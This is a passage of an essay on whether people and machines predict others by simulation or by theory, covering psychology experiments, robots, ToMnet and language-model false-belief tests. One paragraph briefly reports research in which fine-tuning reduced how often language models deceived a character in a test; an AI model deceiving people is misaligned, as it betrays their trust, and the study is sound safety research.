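Nichols and Stich partly retracted their argument in 2003. They had noticed that people are bad at predicting some things, such as biased decisions, but much better at predicting what someone will infer from the evidence. They proposed that accurate mindreading probably depends on simulation and inaccurate mindreading does not. Saxe disagrees, because a theory can be accurate too. People use simplified theories because these usually work, so mistakes should be the exception even if all mindreading relies on theories.

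Saxe is right that accuracy alone isn't evidence of simulation. The proposal looks more plausible for inference, where Heal's problem about relevance is already a reason to doubt that people use a theory.

People can sometimes predict a mistake. In a puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Linda is a bright and outspoken woman who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In informal experiments, Stich and Nichols found that observers predict this answer well. It would be odd if folk psychology contained a principle about this fallacy but none about the effect of owning a mug, so the observers probably make the same mistake about Linda and expect others to agree. If so, they are answering the question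 themselves, just as someone might predict another person's total by adding up the same three numbers, and they don't need pretend beliefs.

### Showing both conditions at once

These disputes were hard to settle because whether a prediction is right or wrong shows too little about how someone made it. In 1999, Perner and his colleagues published another method, which compares how strongly people predict an effect when they see both conditions of an experiment together and when they see only one at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Perner began as an opponent of simulation theory and came to defend a hybrid version.

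Suppose that people's estimates of the area of Brazil depend on which scale of possible answers they have to use, and that each person sees only one scale. An observer who simulates such a person should do best if she also sees only one. Seeing both should make simulation harder, if it makes any difference, as Harris and Goldman had said of the students who heard both halves of Langer's experiment. Seeing both should help an observer who uses a theory, because the contrast draws attention to the factor that the theory is about.

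Perner and colleagues used estimates like this in three experiments. In two of them, the scales differed in length, and observers predicted the resulting bias more strongly when they saw both scales together. This suggests that they used a theory. In the third experiment, free estimates were often far from the truth, while estimates on an appropriate scale were much more realistic. Observers predicted this difference more strongly when they saw the two conditions separately, which suggests that they used simulation.

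Together, the two results show that the method can favour either account. They also don't fit the idea that people simulate beliefs and use a theory for decisions, since every task was about what someone would estimate. Heal's view may fit them better, because a set of realistic options is a reasonable clue to the answer, while the length of a scale seems a poorer reason for changing an estimate.

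But the evidence for theory has another possible explanation. An observer who sees two scales side by side can guess that the experimenter expects them to make a difference. She would then be using a theory about experiments, which she may never use to understand people in ordinary life. The evidence for simulation doesn't have this problem, because those observers saw only one condition and had no contrast from which to guess what the experimenter expected.

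### When my answer is also my prediction

Egocentric errors remain the most popular evidence for simulation. Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that said "Repent". Short and Riggs report that those who agreed thought 60 per cent of other students would too, while those who refused thought only 27 per cent would. Psychologists use the term "social projection" for relying too heavily on oneself to predict others.

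In *Is social projection based on simulation or theory?*, Bazinger and Kühberger (2012) warn that a correlation between people's own answers and their predictions does not show that they simulated anyone. A theory that people are mostly alike would produce the same correlation, as with the Austrian students' colour preferences. In *Is egocentric bias evidence for simulation theory?*, Wallin (2011) argues that a person's own belief is evidence about what others believe, and that theory theory can explain egocentric errors as simply as simulation theory does.

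A calculation shows how much the students could have learned from their own choice. Suppose a student has no idea how many others would wear the sign, and considers every proportion from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. If she then observes a random sample, Bayes' rule gives the proportion she should expect:

expected proportion = (number who agreed + 1) / (number asked + 2)

A student's own choice is a sample of one. If she agreed, she should expect 2/3 of students to agree, and if she refused, 1/3. That difference of 33 percentage points matches the difference between 60 and 27, so the students' predictions could have come from a sensible inference, without pretence or a failure to adjust.

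This doesn't show that they reasoned this way. Students usually know something about their fellow students, so one more choice should have affected their estimates less. Short and Riggs add that a principle such as "others mostly believe what I believe" is simple to state but hard to apply. Nichols and Stich argued in 2003 that an attributor who copied all her own beliefs into her model of the target would find that some contradicted the target's, and would have to remove those and whatever followed from them. Simulation theorists face much the same problem in explaining how someone sets aside what she knows about the almond milk.

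To separate the two explanations of the sign study, researchers could tell each student what one other randomly selected student had decided. A student who relied only on the theory that people are alike should give that choice as much weight as her own, while one who projected her own reaction should give it less.

Researchers can also change people's own decisions and see whether their predictions about others change too. In *To simulate or not*, Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth first had 172 people make choices for themselves in either a high-risk or a low-risk setting, to alter how risky later options would seem. Participants then predicted the choices of two imaginary people, one who liked risk and one who avoided it, in a medium-risk setting. Those used to high risks predicted bolder choices than those used to low ones. This suggests that participants used their own biased decision-making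 to predict the choices, but the effect appeared only for the person who avoided risk.

This is better evidence for simulation than a correlation would be, because the researchers created the bias themselves. The participants also knew how each imaginary person felt about risk, so they had less reason to assume that the person was like them. A theory could still produce the result if the earlier choices had changed only how dangerous the medium risks looked. Someone who applied the principle that cautious people avoid dangerous options would then also make bolder predictions, because fewer options would seem dangerous to her.

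## What would count as simulating or theorising in a machine?

Psychologists have to infer from people's mistakes whether people simulate or theorise. Researchers don't have to infer this for some machines, because an engineer chose how the machine would predict what others do. A few engineers had the two philosophical theories in mind when they chose.

### Systems built to one design or the other

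In *Modeling agents with a theory of mind*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2009) built both a theorising and a simulating design for virtual characters in games that train people in firefighting and crisis management. Each character is a software agent with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and a reasoning process that uses them to choose an action.

Suppose a trainee commanding a fire crew responds slowly to an alarm, and a virtual colleague has to work out why. A theory-based module uses rules about other people, such as the rule that someone who believes an incident is minor will not hurry. A simulation-based module has no such rules. It enters the belief that the incident is minor into the colleague's own reasoning process, gets the result that there is no need to hurry, and attributes that belief to the trainee. If the trainee is actually slow because he is choosing a strategy, both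 modules have led to the same mistake.

In a journal article with the same title, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2012) found that agents with one of the modules did better than agents with neither, and that the simulation-based design had advantages for the developer. One advantage is that the developer can reuse the rules already written for the agent's own reasoning. A theory-based module needs a second version of those rules, phrased as facts about other agents, which someone has to revise whenever the first version changes. This is a good reason for an engineer to choose simulation, but it is weak evidence about people, because human minds were not designed for easy maintenance.

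Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, built a robot, Leonardo, based largely on simulation. Its belief system turns sensor readings into a record of the objects around it. To model a person's beliefs, the robot runs the same system again on the same readings, after converting them to the person's point of view and removing whatever she can't see. In one test, someone swaps two snacks and closes their boxes while the person is away. When she returns, the robot adds the closed boxes to its model of her beliefs but keeps the snacks in that model where she last saw them.

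Leonardo also interprets other people's actions with the system that produces its own. This system links each action to the conditions it requires and the result it should bring about. To act, the robot starts from a goal and chooses a movement to achieve it. To interpret a person, it runs this process in reverse. It matches her movement to one in its own repertoire and infers her goal, using her beliefs instead of its own.

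Leonardo also relies on some theory. A programmer gave it the rule that a person can see whatever lies within a cone in front of her if nothing is in the way, which is the law of sight in geometrical form. The robot uses this small theory to choose the inputs and then runs the simulation on them, which is roughly the division of labour that Goldman proposed for people.

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to goals. Its agents learn by trial and error to maximise reward. In one game, two players collect coins on a grid. Each has a colour that the other doesn't know, and both earn more if they collect coins of either player's colour and avoid a third colour. A player's neural network takes in the state of the board, the player's own goal and a guess at its partner's goal, and produces an action. To improve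 the guess, the player runs the same network with the two players' places exchanged, and adjusts the partner's supposed goal to make the partner's last move as probable as possible. This calculation does the guessing and checking that a simulation theorist needs in order to explain actions. Across three games, the players settled on the right goal about 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

A very different kind of machine can predict what agents will do without needing goals of its own. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what agents would do in small mazes. One part summarises how an agent behaved in earlier mazes, another summarises what it has done so far in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to make the prediction. ToMnet doesn't need to be able to find its own way through a maze. Some of the agents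 it learned to predict were blind, and others could see but had no memory.

Rabinowitz and colleagues gave ToMnet a version of the Sally and Anne test. An agent saw the object it wanted but had to go somewhere else first, and meanwhile the object sometimes swapped places with another. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it went back to the object's old place. ToMnet predicted this pattern even though its input showed the whole maze, and even when no object had ever moved during its training. Nobody had given it a rule about what agents can see, but it had not learned a sharp boundary between what they can and can't see, since it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect an agent.

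This network counts as using a theory only in the broad sense that Stich and Nichols allow, because what it has learned about agents need not take the form of laws. It is also debatable whether the basic version attributes beliefs, since it predicts only behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues later trained it to predict beliefs as well, but this required agents that reported their beliefs at every step. *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts the design to teams, whose members use a ToMnet to predict their teammates, so a machine that makes its own decisions need not use them to predict anyone else's.

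All these systems receive information in which the other agent is already marked out. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, August 2026) proposes a way for a machine to find out which parts of its surroundings are agents. The machine takes a copy of an agent that has already learned some task and tries to predict what happens next, assuming that a similar agent is causing it. It then adjusts the copy to fit what it observes, with a penalty for moving far from the original.

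In their experiment, the original agent had learned to collect food on a grid. The system then observed a different agent heading for the lower left edge while a decoy moved at random. After 35 rounds, its imitation of the observed agent was far better than a random walk and nearly as good as that agent's own performance. Kuhn and colleagues chose an original agent built like the observed one, and they have not tested pairs that differ more. They also report no comparison with a system that started from untrained settings, which would have shown how much the copied agent contributed.

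Whether this is simulation depends on how one interprets the copy. Heal would presumably count a second mechanism that works by the same principles as the first. But the more the copy changes to fit its target, the more it becomes a store of information about that target, as ToMnet's summaries are. One way to compare all these designs is to ask what would happen if an engineer changed how the machine makes its own decisions.

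| System | What it uses to predict others | Would altering its own decision-making change its predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Harbers and colleagues, theory-based | rules about other agents | no |
| Harbers and colleagues, simulation-based | its own reasoning process | yes |
| Leonardo | its own systems, plus a rule about what people can see | yes |
| Raileanu and colleagues' players | its own network with the players exchanged | yes |
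| ToMnet | a separate network trained on others' behaviour | it makes no decisions of its own |
| Kuhn and colleagues' system | an adjusted copy of a trained agent | not once it has made the copy |

### Three things called simulation

Developers train a language model to predict text rather than choosing a design of this kind for it, so whatever happens inside it when it answers a question about Noor is a product of that training. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues consider it unclear whether either theory helps to describe the result, though they see some merit in both. Theory theory might fit because a model could learn folk psychology from its training text, which is full of characters who wonder, want and fail to know things. Little Red Riding Hood, for example, doesn't know that the wolf has taken her grandmother's place. But models also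 often write as a character, which resembles simulation, where someone adopts a point of view and produces what a person in that position would say.

How well this second parallel holds depends on what "simulation" means, and researchers use the word for at least three things that a language model might do.

A model simulates, in the sense that competes with theory theory, when it uses its own way of answering as a stand-in for the target's. If asked what most people will say about Linda the bank teller, the model would solve the puzzle itself and predict that people will give the same answer. If asked whether Noor will go back to the fridge, it would feed her beliefs and desires into whatever process it uses to choose its own actions, then attribute the outcome to her.

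Playing a character is a different case. Given a description of a tired and impatient barista, a model can produce remarks she might make. It may do this by putting her situation through its own decision process, or it may have learned from its training text how tired people talk. In the second case, it is running an information-based simulation, like the programmer with the forest fire.

People also use "simulation" for a kind of prompt in which the user tells the model to take someone's perspective. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) cites two such methods, Think Twice and Decompose-ToM, and the full title of the second describes improving reasoning "through simulation". Such a prompt shows what the user intended, but not what process the model uses to follow it. If the prompt makes the model list what Noor saw before it answers, the model is doing the same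 job as the cone in Leonardo's vision, the part of the robot that worked by theory.

### What belongs to the model itself?

A model can use its own states as a stand-in for Noor's only if it has states of its own that differ from hers. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) adopts a similar requirement for tests, called non-merging, under which a task must clearly separate the subject's mental state from the other person's. Many tests of language models fail this requirement because the model receives the whole text and so has "omniscient knowledge" of the story. A correct answer may then reflect what a character believes or just what the text says.

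The false-belief version of Noor's story meets the requirement, and some evidence suggests that models represent the facts and a character's belief separately. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Bortoletto and colleagues looked for both representations in models' activations. The representation of the facts was fairly stable, but that of a character's belief varied with irrelevant changes to the prompt.

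It is less clear what the model's own decisions are. Hurley defines a simulator as using a mechanism for something other than its primary job. But a language model spends most of its training predicting what many kinds of people would write next, and its developers fine-tune it to answer as a helpful assistant only afterwards. Predicting what Noor would say therefore looks like the network's original job, and answering for itself looks like the later use. Read literally, the definition would make the model's own answers simulations of other people's, which is backwards. A defender could reply that the primary job of a finished product is what people use it for. This seems reasonable, but whether the model is simulating would then depend on its users as well as on the network.

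### One network for everything

Even if that reply works, reuse may become trivial. A language model uses a single network to do arithmetic, translate recipes, recommend restaurants and answer questions about Noor. If using the same network is enough for reuse, then every mental state the model attributes is the result of simulation, and no experiment could show otherwise. By the same standard, people would count as simulators just because each of them has only one brain.

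Using the same network to choose one's own actions and predict a partner's is not enough for simulation. Raileanu and colleagues built a player that did this, as a comparison for their own players. They added a second output to the network that chooses the player's actions, and trained that output to predict the partner's next move. The two outputs shared every layer except the last. This player didn't simulate its partner, because it never worked out what it would do itself with the partner's goal. It had learned to predict the partner from observing moves, as ToMnet does.

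The rival predicted about half of its partner's moves correctly, but it collected as many coins of the useless third colour as of its partner's colour. The self-modelling players did better, but simulation may not be the only reason, because their network also had a place for the partner's goal and the rival's did not.

A stricter criterion would apply to particular components of the network and to what they do. For a model to count as simulating Noor's decision, I would be looking for the following if I had built it:

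1. Some components help to determine what the model chooses when no other agent is involved.
2. The same components help to determine what it predicts Noor will choose, with her beliefs and desires as input.
3. Changing those components shifts both results in the same direction.
4. The change does not alter what the model takes the facts of the situation to be.

Suppose a model runs errands in a virtual café, and an engineer alters some of its components so that it avoids extra trips. If it also becomes less likely to predict that Noor will go back to the fridge after seeing the swap, it meets the third condition. If its predictions about her don't change, they must come from something other than the altered components. The fourth condition rules out the simpler explanation that the model now believes the fridge is further away. That belief would change its predictions whether it simulated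 Noor or used a theory about how people weigh distances.

The first condition concerns what the model chooses, not what it reports that it would choose. Gopnik thought that people apply their theory of mind to themselves as well as to others. If a model did the same, damage to its theory would affect both its descriptions of itself and its predictions about Noor, which would look like reuse.

A network trained on human writing might choose its own actions by working out what an agent in its position would do. It would then use a single store of information about how agents choose, both for itself and for Noor. Stich and Nichols asked whether this information is stored outside the system that makes decisions. Here it is not, so by their test the model would be simulating her. A theory theorist could fairly answer that the model has a theory and also uses it to choose its own actions. The virtual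 café experiment could not show which description is right, but it would still distinguish such a model from one that keeps separate information about other people.

Other researchers try to create overlap between how a model represents itself and how it represents others. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three language models on pairs of prompts, one about the model itself and one about a burglar called Bob, to reduce the difference between the activations the two prompts produced. The models then misdirected Bob much less often, with the smallest model's rate falling from 74 to 17 per cent, and they could still say where Bob thought an object was at least 95 per cent of the time. The training makes the two representations more alike, but it doesn't follow that the models predict Bob's decision by making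 it themselves.

### Is a machine similar enough?

Reuse gives accurate predictions only if the attributor and the target work alike, as Goldman required. Van Duijn and colleagues find it hard to imagine what simulation would be in a language model, because they think simulation requires a body and a mental and emotional life.

This seems too strong as a general verdict. To predict what Noor will conclude when a customer tastes nuts, a model needs to reason about milk and almonds roughly as she does, which doesn't require a body. But a language model can't smell anything or get tired, so it has nothing to reuse when predicting whether she will smell the almonds or how she will behave at the end of a double shift. It must rely on what people have written about smells and tiredness. Heal drew a similar distinction for people between thinking something through and the effects of a pill. More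 cases are like the pill for a machine than for a person.

Agreement between a model's answers and people's answers does not establish the similarity either. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that models need far more text than children do before they begin to pass these tests, while children also learn from pretend play, shared attention and conversation. A model that has learned to give human answers to common questions might be a good stand-in for people on those questions but a bad one on others.

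Engineers can supply some of the missing similarity. Leonardo's body is not shaped like a person's, so a person first imitates the robot's poses until the robot has learned which human posture corresponds to each of its own. Experience can also help. In another of Raileanu and colleagues' games, one player had to hold a door open while the other went through it. A player could use itself as a model of its partner only after learning both roles, and the advantage over rival methods was smaller in this game. ToMnet can model an agent without having learned that agent's role, but it needs to have observed agents of the relevant kind.

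The most suitable target for a language model to simulate may be another copy of itself, because both have the same network and process the same input in the same way. Van Duijn and colleagues report an experiment by Binder and colleagues (2025) that bears on whether models can use this similarity. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it had information beyond the records. But Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

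Even to predict a perfect copy of itself, a model has to know what text the copy has received, just as someone simulating Noor has to know what she saw. If the copy reasons at length in writing before it answers, a model that must predict the answer at once can't go through the same steps. Most models also choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model in Noor's position would go to the fridge 60 per cent of the time and serve the milk 40 per cent of the time. If it predicts its copy by making the choice once itself, the two will agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Always predicting the fridge would be right 60 per cent of the time, but the model can't tell from a single run that the fridge is the more common choice.

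## What mistakes does each account predict in a machine?

If a model predicts its copy's choice by making the choice once itself, it will be wrong 48 per cent of the time, and in half of those cases it will have predicted the fridge when the copy serves the milk. A model that always predicts the fridge will be wrong only 40 per cent of the time, but always in that way. The two procedures therefore differ in which mistakes they produce as well as how many. Simulation, theory and surface cues differ in the same way, although each prediction rests on an assumption that may not hold for a particular machine.

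### From mechanism to mistake

A machine that simulates Noor has to keep its knowledge of the swap out of the pretence. If some of that knowledge gets in, its answers will lean towards what it knows, and its own preferences can affect them in the same way. But a machine may filter its inputs better than people do. Leonardo removed whatever a person couldn't see before it modelled her beliefs, so the absence of these errors is poor evidence against simulation. A machine that uses a theory doesn't consult its own preferences, so changing them should make no difference to its answers unless the theory includes a principle that others are much like the machine. Its mistakes should come from gaps in the theory, such as having no principle about what people can hear.

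A machine that relies on surface cues will repeat whatever the wording makes prominent. If the story mentions almond milk last, the machine may answer "almond" for that reason alone, which looks just like a leak. A tester therefore has to vary the order of mention independently of the facts. Sorting the wrong answers also helps. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested 103 models that take both images and text, counted answers that matched the model's own view separately from other mistakes.

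Simulation should also get worse as the target's thinking becomes less like the machine's. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found one such difference in shopping. They gave 12 models a choice between a standard and a premium product, with cues that presented the purchase either as a treat or as a practical matter. Every model chose the premium product more often as a treat, as people do. But people who see a purchase as a treat also care less about price and more about quality, and only 26 per cent of the model-cue combinations that the researchers could analyse showed both changes. A model that predicted shoppers' choices by choosing for itself should therefore predict correctly that they choose the premium product more often as a treat, but misjudge how much a higher price would put them off.

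For a machine with a theory, the amount of information it has about the target matters more than how closely it resembles the target. ToMnet predicted the behavior of blind agents because it had observed them. A machine that relies on surface cues should give the same answer about any target, as long as the rest of the story is worded the same way. Resemblance and information are hard to separate in a language model, because it learned about people from what people write and probably has the most information about the targets it most resembles.

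Biases allow a sharper comparison. Suppose a model tends to choose the first of two equally good options, and nobody has written about this tendency. If the model simulates other agents, it will predict the same tendency in them, which will be right for a copy of the model but may be wrong for people. A simulating model could still miss the tendency if it affects only real choices, as people's reluctance to sell a mug they own may. A model that uses a theory will miss the tendency because it lacks the information, just as observers missed the effect of choosing a lottery ticket. The exception is if its training text includes other models' answers that reveal the bias. Surface cues could produce the same result as simulation. "Which would you choose?" and "Which would Noor choose?" list the options in the same order, and that order could affect both answers directly.

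Suppose the model puts the same price on a mug whether or not it owns the mug, although it has read that people ask for more once they own one. If it predicts people's prices by simulation, it will leave out this bias. It could add the bias to the pretence, but it would then be using information about people. If it uses a theory that includes the published finding, it will predict the higher price, provided the question leads it to apply that finding. If it relies on surface cues, it may predict the effect for mugs in a laboratory but not for someone selling her bicycle.

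If a tester changes the subject matter but keeps the logic, a machine that uses abstract principles should do as well as before. One that uses local rules of thumb may do worse, so GPT-4o's inconsistency between fruit and films counts against an abstract theory but not against a collection of local rules. A simulating machine's predictions should change only when its own choices do. If its choices treat waiting as worse than walking, it will predict that Noor's do too. A machine that relies on surface cues should fail wherever the wording becomes unfamiliar.

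However, a model may succeed in a new domain without using information about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* that the internal pattern shared by false beliefs and outdated photographs also appears in tasks without natural language. They leave open whether models also have something specific to beliefs.

A theory that consists of one causal model can be used both to predict actions from beliefs and to infer beliefs from actions. If a machine's predictions of what Noor will do imply, by Bayes' rule, a probability of 0.90 that she believed the milk was oat when she served it, the machine should give roughly that figure when asked what she believed. An answer of 0.6 would mean that it used something else for one of the two questions, or that it got the calculation wrong. A simulating machine has to guess beliefs and check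 them one at a time. It may never try the right one, but its judgments of those it does try should be consistent with its predictions. If a machine relies on surface cues, there is no reason to expect its two answers to agree, since different words prompt them.

If an engineer damages the components a machine uses to make its own decisions, a simulation will change along with those decisions, as in the virtual café. A separate theory or a habit of answering from surface cues will not change unless the damage also affects how the machine reads the story. This difference disappears if the machine chooses its own actions with the same theory it applies to Noor.

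| | Simulation | Theory | Surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's own knowledge or preferences | leak into its answers, unless it filters its inputs well | do not leak, unless the theory says that others are like the machine | appear only where the wording makes them prominent |
| A target unlike the machine | more mistakes, unless it can adjust for the difference | more mistakes only if it has little information about the target | same answers, if the wording stays the same |
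| A bias it has but has no information about | predicts it in others, unless the bias affects only real choices | misses it, unless other models' answers reveal it | predicts it if both questions contain the trigger |
| A bias it has read about but lacks | misses it, unless it adds the bias to the pretence | predicts it, if the question brings the finding into play | predicts it only in familiar versions |
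| A new domain with the same logic | predictions change as its own choices change | no change, if the principles are abstract | more mistakes where the wording is unfamiliar |
| Forward prediction and inverse inference | agree for the mental states it tries | agree, if it uses one causal model for both | agree only by accident |
| Damage to its own decision process | predictions shift in the same way, if the damage reaches the shared components | no shift, unless it also uses the theory to choose | no shift, unless the damage affects its reading |

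### Effects that are already in print

The argument from error depended on people having a bias without knowing about it, because simulation should then give the right prediction and theory the wrong one. Either condition may fail for a language model. If it has read about Langer's lottery tickets, it can predict without simulation that buyers who chose their tickets will ask for more money to sell them. It may also lack the bias, in which case simulation would miss the effect and theory would predict it, the reverse of what the argument expects in people.

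This reversal is more likely for some biases than for others. Bini and Jin (2026) tested several families of models with experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. Mistakes about probability, like the one most people make about Linda the bank teller, are therefore good candidates for biases that are described in a model's training data but absent from its own answers. Other biases are stronger in models than in people. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reports that models discount future rewards more steeply and are easier to nudge. A model that simulated people would therefore overestimate their impatience, while one that relied on published discount rates would not.

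To apply the argument, a tester also has to find out what the model itself would choose. Publication makes this harder too, because a model given a famous experiment may produce the answer people gave, whatever it would have chosen in an unfamiliar case. Other researchers also published four failures to reproduce the lottery-ticket effect, so a model that had learned only the original result might confidently predict a difference that doesn't exist. If the model's own choices showed no such bias, it is very unlikely to have made that mistake by simulation.

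Test questions, as well as findings, get into training data. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI found parts of a public test collection in GPT-4's training data. The researchers wrote seven new stories by hand, with questions about what one character thinks another believes or wants, and GPT-4 matched adults overall. So it had not simply memorised the stories, though it may have picked up on features they share with older ones.

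### Stories with one detail changed

One way to look for such features is to change a detail in a familiar story so that the usual answer becomes wrong. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children, and argued that the ability emerged from training on text. Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 with altered stories. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes one in which Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a transparent bag of popcorn. The story says that she can see what is inside, but GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 95 per cent that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

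Surface cues explain this mistake, and it is hard to see what else could. The answer "chocolate" fits only the familiar version of the story, in which the bag is opaque. A theory that includes the law of sight implies that Sam believes there is popcorn in the bag. Simulation gives the same answer, since anyone who imagines looking through the plastic will imagine seeing popcorn. Even if the model's own knowledge had leaked into its answer about Sam, the answer would have been "popcorn", because the model had been told what the bag contained.

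Natalie Shapira and colleagues published further stress tests in 2024. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) summarises both sets of results as showing that small changes made models fail questions they had answered correctly. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and Ullman's stories have been in print for more than three years, so a newer model that passes them may have been trained on them.

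Stories generated at random avoid this problem. For *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) wrote a program that moves characters between rooms and turns the events into sentences. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 were right every time on an exact copy of the Sally and Anne story, but scored 75 and 87 per cent on random stories of the same length. Students who answered questions about the program's stories averaged 96 per cent. The researchers later tested GPT-5.4 on harder questions about stories with 100 events, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is, and its score differed from GPT-4's by only 9 percentage points.

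Part of the difficulty is keeping track of a long story, but the models did better when the researchers asked for the same location as a matter of fact, without mentioning what anyone thought. The researchers sorted the errors of three models. GPT-4 often answered that it did not have enough information, and R1 often ran out of room while reasoning. When a model named a wrong place, it was most often the first place where the characters had met. If the model's own knowledge had leaked into its answer, it should have named the place where the missing character was now. An inaccurate theory of what people see would not favor the first meeting place either, so this error looks like the result of a shortcut for searching the story.

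### False beliefs where there are none

Sam's belief about the popcorn is true, so GPT-3.5 in effect failed a true-belief test. Newer studies find the same error in stories that were not altered to trick models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models on 192 versions of a story in which one character moves an object and another either sees the move or misses it. Larger models did better when the second character missed the move but worse when she saw it.

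Much of this depended on the word "thinks". Some versions ended with what the character thinks ("John thinks the book is in the") and others with what he does ("John goes to get the book from the"), and the model had to supply the location. "Thinks" made models more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones. Fine-tuning on instructions reduced the effect, while further training for reasoning increased it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed activations inside a model and traced the behaviour to a pattern associated with "think".

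Simulation doesn't predict this. When the character has seen everything, a simulating machine has nothing to set aside, so true beliefs should be the easier case. The machine might suppress its own knowledge too readily, as Short and Riggs suggested for the child who avoids saying "green". But if the word "thinks" triggers the suppression, the machine is responding to the wording when it should be responding to the story's events. A machine that applies a theory of seeing and believing should give the same answer for "thinks" and "goes to get", so theory theory doesn't predict the effect either.

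Kouwenhoven and colleagues also discuss a more charitable interpretation. A speaker who knew the book was in the box would normally say John knows it is there. By choosing "thinks", she hints that he may be wrong. A reader who picks up this hint is reasonably inferring something about the speaker, as people also do. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models on the same stories and compared them with 613 people. "Thinks" made both more likely to attribute a false belief to the character, and the effect in people fell well within the range for models. But whether the character had seen the move affected people more than it affected any model. Only 14 of the 41 models responded to it reliably, and the best of them answered 74.5 per cent of items correctly, compared with about 83 per cent for people.

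The charitable interpretation can't explain a result from Rivière and Jones's *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026). They asked models about the character who moved the object, who always knows where it is. The answers of one model, Olmo2 13b, still depended on whether the other character had seen the move. An attributor who tracked the two characters' beliefs separately, by either theory or simulation, would have no reason to answer differently about one character because the other was ignorant.

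All of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and they are much less capable than the strongest current models. The results show how a model can pass false-belief tests for the wrong reason, but they don't establish that today's strongest models do.

### Characters who know too much

People tend to make the opposite mistake and credit others with their own knowledge. In a task that Susan Birch and Paul Bloom published in 2007, people estimate how likely a character is to look in each of several containers, and those who know where the object really is shift some of the probability towards that container. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, gave the task to GPT-5, which put nearly all the probability on the container that matched the character's belief and showed no such bias. GPT-5 could still be simulating the character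 if it filters out its own knowledge well.

Leaks are easier to find when a model speaks as a character. In one scene from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. The model plays a character who is within earshot but doesn't know Spanish, and a companion asks the character what the mechanics said. Each scene had a twin with a different object and hiding place. Zhang subtracted mentions of the twin's details from mentions of the right ones to cancel out lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, characters revealed what was said in a language they didn't know 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and 72 points more often for speech they couldn't hear.

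When Zhang asked separately what the character could understand, most of the models answered correctly, but they leaked just as much in the scenes where they answered correctly. A missing principle about hearing or language therefore doesn't explain these leaks. People show a similar gap. According to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), listeners following a speaker's instructions take account of objects that the speaker cannot see. The leaks thus resemble the mistakes that simulation theorists expect when someone fails to hold back her own knowledge.

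Two further results weaken this interpretation. When Zhang asked models to act as the scene's author and write the character's line, instead of playing the character, they leaked nearly as much. Zhang suggests that models have learned to continue a scene from everything on the page, since novelists often translate foreign speech for the reader. Separately, changing only the layout of the scene's data raised one model's rate from zero to 62 points. Neither a theory of minds nor a simulation of one should depend on layout, so surface cues at least partly determine whether the leak occurs.

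The strongest current models mostly avoid the problem. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rarely leaked in any of the main conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked at 26 points in one of them, but at only 3 when it reasoned for longer. Zhang also found that removing from the text whatever the character can't perceive, before the model receives it, remedies the problem without requiring any skill from the model. Leonardo filtered its sensor readings in the same way.

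A model can attribute its own preferences to others, as well as its own knowledge. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model read transcripts of negotiations and identified a negotiator's top priority 15 percentage points more often when its own payoffs matched that negotiator's than when they were reversed. This result fits simulation, but it also fits a theory that others want similar things. The model may also have relied on surface cues, because its "own" preferences were a table of points in its prompt and it could have copied from the table.

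Sometimes a model attributes the right belief and then fails to use it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* gives the example of Mary, who picks up a can of chips in a supermarket without knowing that the chips are mouldy. Models correctly answer that she is unaware of the mould, but often predict that she will report it instead of paying. A machine that used a single causal model to get from her belief to her action would not make this mistake. The wrong prediction could come from a simulation that included the model's own knowledge of the mould, or from a learned association between mouldy food and complaints.

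### People who calculate

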